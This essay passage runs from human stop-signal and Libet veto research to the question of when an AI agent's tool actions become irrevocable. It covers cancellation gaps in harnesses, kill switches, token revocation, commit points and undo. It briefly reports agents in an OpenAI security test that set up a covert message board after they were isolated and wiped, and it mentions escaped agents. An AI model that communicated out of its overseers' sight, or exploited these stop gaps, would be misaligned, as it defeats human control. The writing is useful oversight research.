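McGarry argues in his 1999 thesis, *On the nature of stopping a voluntary action*, that there is no ballistic stage even before the muscle becomes active. He had developed the idea of a "phantom" point of no return with Ian Franks. In his experiments, people tried to stop a movement they were making as fast as they could. In some cases the muscle still became active, but more weakly than usual from the start, so the attempt to stop must have reduced the drive to the muscle before any activity appeared.

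McGarry proposes that there is a point after which some muscle activity is certain to appear, but a stop signal can still weaken it. This point can therefore be mistaken for the start of an unstoppable process. He acknowledges that the muscle recordings also fit another account, in which the final process is unstoppable but produces a weak burst because the stop signal had already weakened the command sent by an earlier stage.

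To decide between these accounts, McGarry studied the spinal cord, the last stage before the muscle. A small electric shock to a nerve can make a muscle twitch through a spinal reflex called the H-reflex. This reflex normally grows stronger shortly before a voluntary movement, so its size indicates how ready the nerve cells that drive the muscle are to fire. If there were a final ballistic process, it should be running in the spinal cord during this short period. McGarry found that trying to stop changed the reflex even then, which he calls strong evidence against a ballistic process.

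McGarry proposes that commands to move and commands to stop work against each other all the way down to the nerve cells that drive the muscle, and he used computer simulations to show that the idea works. His account can produce both the rate at which people fail to stop and weak bursts of muscle activity. The race model also predicts the failure rate well, but it can't produce a weak burst because in it a muscle receives either its full command or none.

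### A threshold in the finger

Ramawat and colleagues found a limit in finger force rather than in time. They had 19 people hold down a mouse button and lift their finger when an arrow appeared. On 30% of trials, a red octagon replaced the arrow, which meant they should keep the button down. A sensor on the button measured the finger's force a thousand times a second.

On ordinary trials the force began to drop 451 ms after the arrow, and the button came up at 572 ms. The release took about 120 ms, and a person could reverse it during that time. On average, each person had 42 trials in which the finger began to let go but pressed down again before the button came up.

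The researchers compared the force at the moment when it was falling fastest. When people reversed the release, the sensor still read more than 0.4 volts at that moment, or about 1 newton, the weight of 100 grams. When the button came up, the sensor read less than 0.3 volts, or about 0.7 newtons. They suggest that the button is bound to come up once the force drops below some level between these two.

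This threshold depends at least partly on the mouse. A button comes up when the finger presses less hard than the spring beneath it, so a stiffer spring would raise the threshold. The way the researchers compared trials may also exaggerate the gap between 0.3 and 0.4 volts. When someone reverses a release, the force falls fastest just as the reversal takes hold, which has to happen while there is still a good deal of force left. In a completed release, the force falls fastest near the end. The gap therefore doesn't prove that someone whose force had dropped below it could no longer have pressed down again.

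The experiment shows why a fixed number of milliseconds describes the limit poorly. People who pressed harder at the start of a trial let go later and more slowly, and they found it easier to stop because their fingers had further to go before the button came up.

A threshold could also exist in the brain. Noble, Griffin and Garagnani (2025), in *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action*, ran a computer model of six brain areas for about six million steps without input. Random activity built up in the model's learned circuits. Sometimes it died away, and sometimes a whole circuit became fully active, which the researchers treat as a decision to act. Ten of the twelve circuits showed a clear gap between small peaks of activity and full ones. Noble and colleagues conclude that each of these ten circuits has a level beyond which its activity always rises to the maximum, because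 its cells excite one another. That level ranged from 10% to 70% of a circuit's maximum.

A ballistic stage could plausibly arise this way, but the simulated circuits received no stop signal. Once activity reaches the threshold, it keeps growing if nothing opposes it, and McGarry's results suggest that something can oppose it in people.

### A test that could separate them

A direct test would use one movement and the same volunteers, and vary only how fast they can stop. The stop signal could be a loud tone on some trials and a faint one on others. In each condition, the researchers would measure the stopping time *L* from muscle activity and find the latest time at which a signal still prevents the movement.

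If the loud tone shortens *L* by 40 ms, the limit should move 40 ms closer to the movement. Subtracting *L* from the limit gives the ballistic stage *B*. If *B* is close to zero for both tones, the point of no return reflects only stopping time. If *B* stays at, say, 30 ms however fast people stop, the movement has a ballistic stage of 30 ms. The 50 ms estimate above is much weaker evidence, because it comes from subtracting a stopping time for fingers from a limit for feet, measured in different people.

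Researchers could also check for a point of no return by slowing the last part of the movement, following the reasoning of Osman and colleagues. Any extra time that doesn't help people stop must fall within a ballistic stage.

### Stopping in the middle of a sequence

Longer actions usually consist of several short ones. A typist, for example, could in principle stop between any two keystrokes in a word, or she might start the whole word as one unit and have to finish it.

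Gordon Logan tested this in 1982 in *On the Ability to Inhibit Complex Movements*. He had skilled typists stop when they heard a tone. They usually typed only another letter or two and did not finish the word. The main exception was "the", which they tended to finish.

The number of extra letters is about what one would expect from the time it takes to stop a single keypress. At 60 words a minute, counting five characters to a word, a typist hits a key every 200 ms. If she needs 200 ms to stop, she will type one more letter. At 100 words a minute the keys are 120 ms apart, and she will type one or two. If the slower typist is typing "yesterday" and the tone sounds as she hits the "e", she ends up with "yes". Each letter has its own point of no return, but she can still stop before finishing the word until shortly before its last letter.

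How late a person can stop an action depends less on its length than on the size of the units in which they launch it. Someone who has typed "the" many thousands of times seems to launch it as a single unit, so a stop tone has to come before the first letter to keep them from finishing the word. An agent that deletes emails one at a time can be stopped partway, like a typist in the middle of "yesterday", but a single request to delete three hundred emails is like "the" and has to be stopped before it is launched.

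### Acting on the early signal

If a computer can detect a movement before it starts, it could also carry out the action sooner than the person can. Blankertz and colleagues describe an attempt to do this for emergency braking. Eighteen people in a driving simulator followed 20 metres behind a car at 100 km/h, which occasionally braked sharply. Recordings from the scalp and leg showed that they intended to brake before they pressed the pedal. A simple detector running during the drive would have saved about 130 ms, or 3.66 metres of braking distance. A later experiment with 20 people in a real car on a test track confirmed that the brain and muscle signals appeared early.

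The time saved is time in which the driver could have changed her mind. She may begin to brake and then see that it is better to steer around the obstacle. She can still call off the movement if her foot controls the brake, but not if the detector has already applied it. Detectors can also raise false alarms, which probably explains some of the red lights without a movement in the game with the floor button. A machine that pressed the button at each detection would have pressed it then too.

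Blankertz and colleagues warn against triggering any critical action from early brain signals, because the person loses the chance to reconsider and veto it. A designer could not solve this problem by having the machine wait until the point of no return has passed. They expect this point to vary from trial to trial and say it may be impossible to tell, on any one trial, whether a person has reached it.

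## Can the will veto an action at the last moment?

The idea that a person can veto a movement her brain is already preparing comes from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Libet, 1999) reviews his experiments on whether people become aware of wanting to move before or after the readiness potential begins.

Nine volunteers flicked a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds. After each flick, they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the wish to move. Libet averaged the readiness potential over 40 flicks at a time.

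The readiness potential began about 550 ms before the muscle became active, or about 1,050 ms before when people said they had roughly planned when to move. In both cases, the wish to move came about 200 ms before the muscle activity. To check how accurately people timed events with the clock, Libet gave them weak electrical pulses on the hand at random times. They reported the pulses about 50 ms too early, so he corrected the time of the wish to 150 ms before the movement. By this reckoning, the brain had been preparing each flick for about 400 ms before the person knew she wanted to make it.

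Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary movements unconsciously, but he thought that consciousness could still prevent them. He argued that in the last 50 ms before a movement, the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord and the rest of the cortex can no longer intervene, leaving a person about 100 ms to veto the movement after noticing the wish to make it. McGarry's reflex measurements, however, suggest that a stop can still have some effect in those last 50 ms. Others have called the veto "free won't". Libet described urges "bubbling up" in the brain and conscious will choosing which to let through. He added that this view suits religious ethics, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

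### How good is the evidence for a veto?

Libet's volunteers sometimes said they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. He had no brain recordings of these cases because his computer saved a recording only when the muscle became active. He therefore studied movements planned for a set time, and found that volunteers could cancel them 100 to 200 ms beforehand. A large readiness potential came before the cancellation, which he took as a sign that they had been preparing to move. But a volunteer who knows from the start that she will hold back may never have intended to move.

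The length of Libet's window also depends on people's reports of when they felt the wish, and later events can change those reports. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which people heard a beep 5 to 60 ms after pressing a button. They reported a later intention to press when the beep came later. In another experiment, a magnetic pulse to the brain 200 ms after a movement made people report an earlier intention. Neither the beep nor the pulse could have changed when the intention occurred, so people must partly work out its timing afterwards.

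Experiments that used random beeps, and did not ask people to read a clock, suggest that people first become aware of an intention more than a second before they move. If that estimate is more accurate than Libet's, people have far longer to change their minds than he thought.

The 550 ms figure is also open to doubt. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, suggests that some of the early brain activity came from planning that people did not report, since they knew they had to move fairly soon. In 5 of 37 cases in Libet's data, the readiness potential began only about 270 ms before the movement, close to the time of the wish.

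### Does the veto have unconscious causes too?

If unconscious brain activity produces the wish to move, it presumably also produces the decision to veto it. The person would then become aware of the veto, like the wish, only after her brain had produced it. *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* argues more generally that any theoretical objection to conscious causes of action applies equally to a conscious veto, or "free won't".

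Libet's own earlier work makes the problem worse, because it indicated that the brain needs about half a second of activity before a person becomes aware of something. If she becomes aware of vetoing a movement 100 ms before it is due, the activity behind the veto would have to begin about 600 ms before the movement. That is slightly before the readiness potential starts and well before she knows there is anything to veto.

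One response is to accept that the veto begins unconsciously but still call it free, because it is the person's own choice. *Preconscious Free Will* points out that people are often conscious of the results of a mental process but not of how it works. For example, a reader is aware of the words and their sound in her head, but not of the processes that turn print into language. Libet rejected this solution. He argued that nobody holds a person responsible for what she does during an epileptic seizure, and he saw no reason to treat any other unconscious process differently.

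He replied that controlling an action differs from becoming aware of a wish. He wrote that no theory of mind and brain logically requires specific brain activity to precede and determine a conscious act of control, and that no experiment had shown that it does. He also distinguished awareness from its content, in this case the decision to veto. Becoming aware of the veto might take half a second of unconscious activity, and unconscious processes might supply the considerations for and against it, but the decision could still be conscious.

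This makes a conscious veto conceivable but gives no evidence for one. It also implies more than Libet intended. If a conscious decision can occur without earlier brain activity that determines it, a conscious decision to start moving could too, and the case for limiting the will to vetoes would rest entirely on his timings.

### Experiments on choosing to hold back

When a person decides not to move, researchers have no movement or signal from which to time the decision. Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, looked for the decision with brain imaging instead. Their volunteers prepared hand movements, then chose whether to make them or cancel them at the last moment. An area of the frontal lobes where the two halves of the brain face each other was more active when people cancelled. Brass and Haggard suggest that this area is part of a control system for withholding actions that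 people themselves intended.

The images are too slow to show how late the decision came. The researchers also had to trust that people had prepared the movements they cancelled. Later experiments with other tasks point to a wider network. According to *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, this network includes the pre-supplementary motor area and areas at the side of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes.

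People's accounts of what they chose can be wrong. In *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (2009), Kühn and Brass added a choice to the stop-signal task. On some trials, a decision signal appeared instead of the stop signal, and volunteers could choose whether to press or hold back. If they pressed after a decision signal, they then said whether they had decided to press or had been too late to stop.

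The race model gives a way to check her answer. Suppose the decision signal comes 200 ms after the cue to press, and she presses at 300 ms. She has had only 100 ms to see the signal, decide and act, so the press must already have been under way. *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that volunteers sometimes said they had decided on presses that, judging by their speed, had begun before they could decide. The experiment did not test whether people make the same mistake about holding back, but it is a reason for caution about Libet's volunteers, whose reports were the only evidence that they had vetoed spontaneous urges.

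Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for brain activity that comes before a choice to hold back. The colour of a circle signalled whether people should press a key at once, press after the shortest possible delay, not press, or choose between pressing at once and delaying. Of each person's 560 trials, 160 were free choices. The most common instruction was to press at once, and quick presses on those trials earned money. This was meant to keep people ready to press, so that delaying would take some restraint.

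The researchers measured a slow brain wave that builds up while someone waits for a signal to act. In the 13 people with usable recordings, the wave was weaker before the circle appeared when they went on to choose to delay than when they chose to press at once. It did not differ in this way when the circle told them which to do. The difference was clearest between 150 and 50 ms before the circle, when people could not yet have known that they would have a choice. Filevich and colleagues therefore argue that the choice depended partly on how ready the brain already was to press.

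The title overstates the result, because people in the analysed trials only delayed their movements and never cancelled them. The researchers also had to infer the free choices from reaction times, counting the slower half of each person's presses as delayed. Some of those presses may have been slow for other reasons, such as inattention, but quick and delayed presses were about 600 ms apart, which is too long for inattention to explain most of the difference. Filevich and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small.

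Libet could accept the finding even if it holds up. He had allowed that unconscious factors feed into a veto, and a difference between averages shows that the state of the brain influences the choice, but not that it determines the choice. Researchers would need to predict nearly every individual choice to refute him. Even then, he could perhaps call whatever they used for the prediction a "factor", which makes his position very hard to test.

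### A build-up without a decision

Libet needed a veto because he took the readiness potential as a sign that the brain had already set a movement going. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012. Activity in the brain's motor areas is always fluctuating, and a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. Write *x* for the level of activity. Over a short time Δ*t* it changes by

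(*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + noise

*I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which might come from knowing that one is supposed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which pulls activity down more strongly the higher it gets. Without noise, activity would settle at *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak balance. If the push is 1 and the leak is 0.5, that level is 2. If the threshold is 3, the person moves only when random fluctuations raise activity to that level.

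In the model, a gradual rise appears in the recordings because researchers align them to the moment of movement and average backwards. Averaging a river's level before every flood would likewise show it rising for days, even though most rises do not end in a flood and a flood was not yet certain when the water began to rise. The decision in the model happens when the activity crosses the threshold, within about 150 ms of the movement.

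If Schurger's account is right, there is no early unconscious decision for the will to overrule. The wish to move, which Libet placed 150 ms before the movement, might arise at about the same time as the decision. Something could still veto the movement at the last moment by lowering the activity or raising the threshold, but Schurger's model does not include such a mechanism.

In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can control the readiness potential. Participants pressed a pedal whenever they liked, 300 times, and after each press saw a score for the size of the preceding readiness potential. They could try any mental strategy to lower the score, as long as they moved normally. The researchers found no evidence that any of the 19 people in the analysis could do it, and suggest that the potential is an involuntary part of voluntary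 movement. Schurger's account offers an explanation, since it holds that activity has to climb to the threshold before every movement.

### Early and late decisions

Researchers still disagree about when the brain commits to moving. On early-decision views, it commits up to a second or more before the movement starts. On late-decision views, early brain activity makes a movement more likely, but the brain commits only just before the movement starts.

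The best human evidence for an early decision comes from electrodes inside the brain. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes recordings from 1,019 nerve cells in 12 people who moved a finger at will. From 256 cells in the supplementary motor area, researchers could predict the decision with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the moment people reported making it. Brain imaging has predicted choices earlier but much less accurately. In an experiment that Liljenström reviews, activity several seconds ahead showed which hand a person would use with at most about 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that mouse actions could also be predicted several seconds ahead. *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* reports the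 same from single nerve cells in eight areas of the mouse brain.

Many such predictions are based on comparing brain activity just before a movement with activity earlier in the same trial. Brain activity drifts slowly, so two moments a few seconds apart will usually differ even if the person made no decision between them. A fairer comparison needs trials in which the person waits just as long and then doesn't move.

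Jeay-Bizot's *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, published in eLife in 2026 as a preprint with public reviews, reports an experiment of this kind. Fifteen people looked at pictures of nature. On some trials they pressed a key when they wanted the next picture, and on others the computer changed the picture after a similar wait. A program was then used to distinguish the two kinds of trial from half a second of brain activity. A slow build-up was visible about a second before the keypress, but the program could not reliably tell the trials apart until about 100 ms before it. When the brain activity was compared with an earlier part of the same trial, as is usual, the program seemed to succeed much sooner, even on simulated data that contained no sign of a coming movement.

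eLife's reviewers praised the comparison but doubted that it rules out an early decision. With 15 people, the experiment could have missed a faint early signal, and the program did slightly better than chance before the last 100 ms. One reviewer also objected that the two kinds of trial differ in whether the person moves, which is not the same as whether she intends to.

Noel, Bockbrader and Bertoni (2025) add some support for the late view in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*. They studied movements made through a brain-machine interface, a device that turns brain activity into movement, and found that responses in the motor cortex coincided with the felt start of the intention. But the motor cortex is one of the last stages before a movement, so other areas could have been active earlier.

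Researchers who argue that the decision comes late have shown that a build-up of brain activity before every movement does not prove an early decision. They have not ruled one out, and recordings from inside the brain are the hardest evidence for them to explain. Jeay-Bizot's dissertation, *From intention to action* (2026), concludes only that the field has yet to show that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them.

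### Stopping oneself and being stopped

A veto in Libet's sense comes from the person who is about to move. In the stop-signal task, the order to stop comes from outside, as it did in the red-light game. Filevich (2012) notes in *Intentional inhibition of human action* that most experiments on withholding actions use external signals. The same distinction separates an AI agent that abandons a plan on its own from one that an overseer halts.

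With an external stop signal, the experimenter knows to the millisecond when stopping began and can work out how long it took. When a person changes her mind unprompted, nobody can see when she starts to do so, so a veto has no stop-signal reaction time. A veto might be quicker than stopping at a signal, because she has no signal to notice and recognise, or slower, if she has to weigh up whether she wants to act.

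An external signal takes about 150 ms to reduce muscle activity, so a veto that took as long would come too late for Libet's 100 ms window. But perceiving the signal takes up much of that time. The frontal activity that Jana and colleagues recorded came only about 40 ms before muscle activity began to fall. A veto that started at this frontal stage and used the same final pathway would need only those 40 ms, which would fit within the window.

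Nobody has shown that the will can veto an action at the last moment. Experiments on self-chosen inhibition pick out the pre-supplementary motor area, which was also more active during successful stops in Kemp and colleagues' experiment. This hints that self-chosen and stimulus-driven inhibition share machinery. *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition* (Schel, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) compared the two directly by scanning the same people during both kinds of task. But brain imaging is too slow to time the last 40 ms.

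The red-light game partly supports Libet, because players could still hold back until about 200 ms before the movement, which makes a veto during the readiness potential physically possible. But the game gives no evidence that a person can produce the veto unprompted, or that consciousness produces it. Libet's critics have some evidence that the earlier state of the brain influences a choice to hold back. That bears on whether the choice is free in Libet's sense, but a veto with unconscious causes would stop the movement just as well.

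## At which step does an AI agent's action become irrevocable?

Unlike a keypress, which happens within one body and takes about half a second, an agent's action can pass through several computers that belong to different companies, and it may wait in a queue for hours before it changes anything. Whoever controls one of these computers can stop the action only while it is there, so each controller's last chance comes at a different time.

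*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents inside companies. The paper names seven points in an agent's cycle at which a control system could step in: forming a plan, retrieving information, choosing a tool, filling in its arguments, committing the action, receiving the result and sealing the record. Until the action is committed, blocking it is enough, because the call exists only inside the company's own software. After that, someone has to repair or offset the effect.

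### From text to effect

The model writes a tool call piece by piece. If the overseer cuts off the output partway through a call, the harness normally can't run the unfinished request. Calls the model has already finished still go ahead. Tallam considers the planning stage the most powerful place to intervene, because some plans are harmful only as a whole. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential document, summarise it and send email, but not to email the summary to an outsider. Few of today's harnesses give a control system access at the planning stage.

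While the harness reads and checks the finished call, the call is only data in memory and can be discarded without effect, provided the harness detects the order to stop. In the framework that *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes, a stop sets a flag, which the harness checks while it works through the tool calls. Joshi warns that a harness that checks only once per step can run a tool after the order to stop. If the model has asked for five deletions in one step and the order arrives after the first, the other four may still happen. Checking before every tool prevents this. Joshi also lists a less obvious fault, in which a stop arrives during the wait before a retry and the harness treats it as an ordinary failure.

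Once the harness has started a tool, a stop request has to reach the tool as well. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) forwards a cancellation only to tools that support it. Whether a tool can respond may depend on details the owner never sees. Khan found that in Python, a cancellation cleanly stopped a tool that regularly handed control back to the main program, but not the same tool running on a separate thread. In JavaScript, the cancellation failed even without a separate thread.

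Time limits had similar faults. In three of the six frameworks Khan tested, a tool could still take effect after the caller had received a timeout. Another framework, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the work had finished. OpenAI's development kit avoided the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it could not interrupt. Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, in which a task can receive a cancellation only if it regularly reports that it is still running. The test task stopped in time only when it sent these reports.

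The surest way to stop a tool on the owner's own computer is to kill its processes through the operating system, though this loses any partial work. Once a request has reached another company's server, the owner can only ask that server to drop it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such cancellations optional and sends them as notifications, which get no reply. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols, and quotes this standard's rule that the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Another standard, A2A, promises only an attempt to cancel. According to Agent Client Protocol's *request cancellation stabilized* (2026), a cancelled request under that protocol may return a partial result, so some of the work may already have happened.

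A server may also reply that it has accepted a job and then queue it. The action looks finished to the agent, although nothing has changed yet. The agent's owner may have no way to withdraw the job, while the server's operator could still delete it from the queue an hour later. In that case, the owner's commit point is when the server accepts the job, and the operator's is when the job runs.

After the change, other programs and people begin to act on it. Zhan and colleagues set up a smart home in which a planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule that named the wrong device. In a typical run with a late alarm, seven wrong lamp commands had taken effect when the alarm went off, and thirteen more followed, starting 7.6 seconds later. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the thirteen, because the assistant had already read it and kept it in memory. Emptying the queue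 would hardly have helped, because agents had issued the commands for only one of the 76 effects that the researchers counted as still preventable at the alarm. Taking away the assistant's permission to control the lamp did prevent the remaining commands.

### Why killing the agent may not kill the action

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. They mostly belong to different parties, and the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers.

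| Where the stop acts | What it achieves | What it can leave behind | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No new output | Earlier instructions, which may still run | Model provider |
| Connections to tools | The program loses a tool | Retries, or another route to the same end | The agent's operator |
| The program's server | The program ends | A new copy of the program elsewhere | Operator or cloud company |
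| The model's servers | The model stops answering | The program, with tool calls already under way | Model provider |
| The processors | No access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes dark | Effects on other systems, and possibly damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

None of these stops undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. In Perez's words, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) similarly notes that stopping an agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge may require several kill switches at once, and that somebody first has to find out who owns each of them. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed provides for halting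 an agent at several sites at once.

Even an order to shut down the program's server may take effect only after a delay. Many companies run their software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and everything it needs, and use a system called Kubernetes to start and stop them. According to Kubernetes' *Termination of Pods*, a deletion normally gives the containers 30 seconds to finish before the system kills whatever is still running. Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices* explains that the countdown begins alongside the first request to exit, and that developers can lengthen it, for example to 60 seconds. The delay lets a program save its work and close its connections, but a harness that ignores the first request can keep working until the time runs out. An agent that deletes one email every five seconds could delete about six more in 30 seconds. An administrator can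 set the delay to zero, at the risk of cutting off work halfway.

Other agents may carry on too. An agent often hands parts of its job to subagents, and stopping one can release work that was waiting for it. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model can cancel a subtask. The system kills the process but lets dependent tasks go ahead, with a note in place of the missing result, unless the coordinator also changes those tasks. If one subtask checks that a backup is complete and the next deletes the originals, cancelling the check could trigger the deletion. According to the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, agents in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel that have already received a message continue after a cancellation.

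New agents can also take up the work of stopped agents. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an OpenAI security test used a shared software repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that after the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, newly started agents built another board within two days.

An agent's credentials can also keep working after the owner revokes them. A program often proves its right to use a service with a token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. Some services look up each token in a central list, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting it until it expires, even if the owner has closed the agent's account. If a token lasts an hour and the owner revokes it after ten minutes, a subagent with a copy could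 use it at such a service for another fifty minutes.

Tallam's design limits this risk by giving each handover of authority between agents its own expiry time. The last agent in the chain holds only unexpired permissions that every agent before it also held. A shorter lifetime leaves less time for a forgotten copy to do damage. But neither expiry nor revocation cancels a request that a service has already accepted.

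### The exact commit point in a database

Databases have an exact commit point because they group changes into transactions, in which either every change happens or none does. Suppose a transaction takes £100 from one account and adds it to another. The database prepares both changes, then writes a commit record to a log on disk. If the power fails before this record is complete, the database cancels both changes when it restarts, but if the power fails afterwards, it restores both from the log. The action becomes irrevocable once the commit record is complete, even if the program that asked for it never receives a reply.

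A tool may make an agent's action irrevocable before the agent or its owner sees any result. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents change records in SQLite, a common small database. The tool committed each update before it returned its result, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to cancel. An overseer who waits for this tool's result before deciding whether to stop it will always be too late.

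Some transactions span several databases, for example when a shop keeps its stock in one and its orders in another. Two-phase commit ensures that either all the databases commit the transaction or none do. A coordinating program first sends each database a request to prepare. Each database does the work, saves enough information to complete or cancel it, and votes on whether to commit. If all vote yes, the coordinator records the decision in its own log and sends the databases the command to commit.

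After voting yes, a database is "in doubt": it keeps the affected records locked and can neither complete nor cancel the transaction until it receives the coordinator's decision. A stop sent to the stock database at this stage has no effect. The stop has to reach the coordinator before the coordinator logs its decision. If the coordinator crashes after the vote, the databases may have to wait until it recovers. An administrator can force one of them to cancel, but the other may commit, and the shop would then have an order without the matching change in its stock.

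Most tool calls don't use two-phase commit, but an owner who kills the harness between a request and its reply faces a similar doubt. The request may have been lost, may be waiting in a queue or may have gone through, and the program that would have received the reply is no longer running. She has to ask the service what happened, since repeating the request could carry out the action twice. When LangGraph, one of the frameworks Khan tested, resumed after a pause for approval, it reran the interrupted step from the beginning, so any effect that came before the pause happened again. To guard against such repeats, a program can attach a unique token to each request so that the service recognises a duplicate. Tallam includes this token among the things to save just before an action commits.

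### When finished steps need compensation

A long job can't easily be a single transaction, because it would keep records locked for hours. Database researchers therefore developed the saga, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. A saga divides the job into steps that commit separately and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the finished steps in reverse order.

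Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but finds no rental car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The airline may still keep a fee, and another traveller may have missed out on the seat while it was booked. Each booking had its own commit point, with no single commit point for the whole trip.

Killing the agent in the middle of a saga can make matters worse. If the owner kills it after the hotel booking, both bookings stand and the program that would have cancelled them is gone, so she must cancel them herself or start another program to do it. Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the accident they want to prevent. Stopping an agent cleanly likewise means dealing in turn with each scheduled task and each instruction already sent.

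Developers have prepared compensating actions in several ways. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, in which a language model writes the compensating actions while planning the job, and STRATUS, in which a separate undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken so far. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that recovery planned by a language model is expensive and prone to invented steps. RAC instead has developers specify in advance how to undo each action. This is more predictable, but it works only if a suitable compensating action exists. Nobody can unsend a delivered email, and Tallam would require explicit permission for any action that can't be undone.

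Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes what an agent knows from what it has changed in the world. Loading a copy of the conversation saved before a payment makes the agent forget that it sent the money, but the money is still gone. If the agent then continues, it may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, finds that very few systems can reverse external effects such as payments or deletions. Reversing an effect later requires the system to record what the agent did and why at the time of the action.

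### How recoverable different actions are

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions by what it would take to recover from them. In their scheme, the earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone has a complete record of it, the agent or its owner can write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The table adapts their five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
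|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing, since nothing has changed | Looking up a record in a database |
| Locally undoable | Writing back a saved copy | An edit to a private file |
| Undoable with another party's help | A decision or work by someone else | Lost access rights that only an administrator can restore |
| Compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | A hotel booking with a fixed cancellation fee |
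| Irreversible | No action is enough | A confidential email that the recipient has read |

They rank compensable actions as easier to recover from than those that need another party's help to undo, because the owner knows the cost in advance and can act alone. The other party may take days or refuse.

Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the reading class. Of the other 203, which change something, they rated 115 as irreversible, more than half. These ratings are drafts and fairly uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, only 75 ratings stayed the same, while 67 moved to a less recoverable class and 6 to a more recoverable one. Some of the disagreement was about whether an action counts as irreversible when it also notifies other people.

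A tool's name often isn't enough to determine its class. Closing a browser tab, for example, can destroy unsaved text even though it sounds harmless. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening the tab restored text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. An action's class can also change over time, as when the 30-day limit for restoring an email from Gmail's trash expires.

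Undoing an action can destroy other people's work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the other person's work along with the agent's mistake. A method that compared and merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Similarly, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. Reversal is therefore safest soon after the action, before others have built on it.

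### A deletion and a payment

Suppose an agent finishes writing two tool calls at the same moment, one to delete a file on its own computer and one to pay a supplier. The times below are invented and are measured from that moment.

The harness starts both tools after 0.03 seconds. The operating system removes the file at 0.04 seconds, which makes the deletion irrevocable. The payment tool first sends the payment company a request to reserve the money, which takes until 0.8 seconds, and then checks the invoice against the order. At 3 seconds it sends the request to collect the money. The payment becomes irrevocable at that point because the tool can't withdraw this request, although the payment company doesn't book the payment until 3.2 seconds.

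| The owner kills both tools at | The file | The payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 seconds | Still there | Not yet collected |
| 2 seconds | Gone | Money reserved but not collected |
| 3.1 seconds | Gone | Request on its way, and the payment will go through |
| 10 seconds | Gone | Complete, and only a refund can offset it |

If the owner needs two seconds to stop the agent after the first sign of trouble, she can prevent the payment as long as that sign appears less than one second after the model finishes writing. To save the file, she would need that sign almost two seconds before the model finishes.

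Whether stopping the agent at two seconds prevents the payment also depends on how she does it. If she only cancels the agent's run while the payment tool continues on a separate thread, the tool will still collect the money a second later. If she stops the container, a 30-second grace period could give the tool enough time to finish. Revoking the agent's token blocks the payment only if the payment company checks for revocations.

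Requiring approval for the payment might not have protected the file. In all five frameworks that Khan tested with an approval step, one call could wait for a decision while another from the same step went ahead. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph, and all 577 actions due in the same step as the approval request took place during the pause. This also happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real language models. It seems to be rarer in ordinary use, since models working on more realistic customer-service tasks made their changes one at a time.

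How much the owner can recover depends on more than which action committed first. If she has a complete backup of the file, she can restore it exactly, even though she never had a realistic chance to stop the deletion. She had nearly three seconds to stop the payment, but once it has gone through, she needs a refund and may lose a fee. Without a backup, the file is lost for good, and the payment is easier to put right.

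## How quickly have overseers stopped AI agents in practice?

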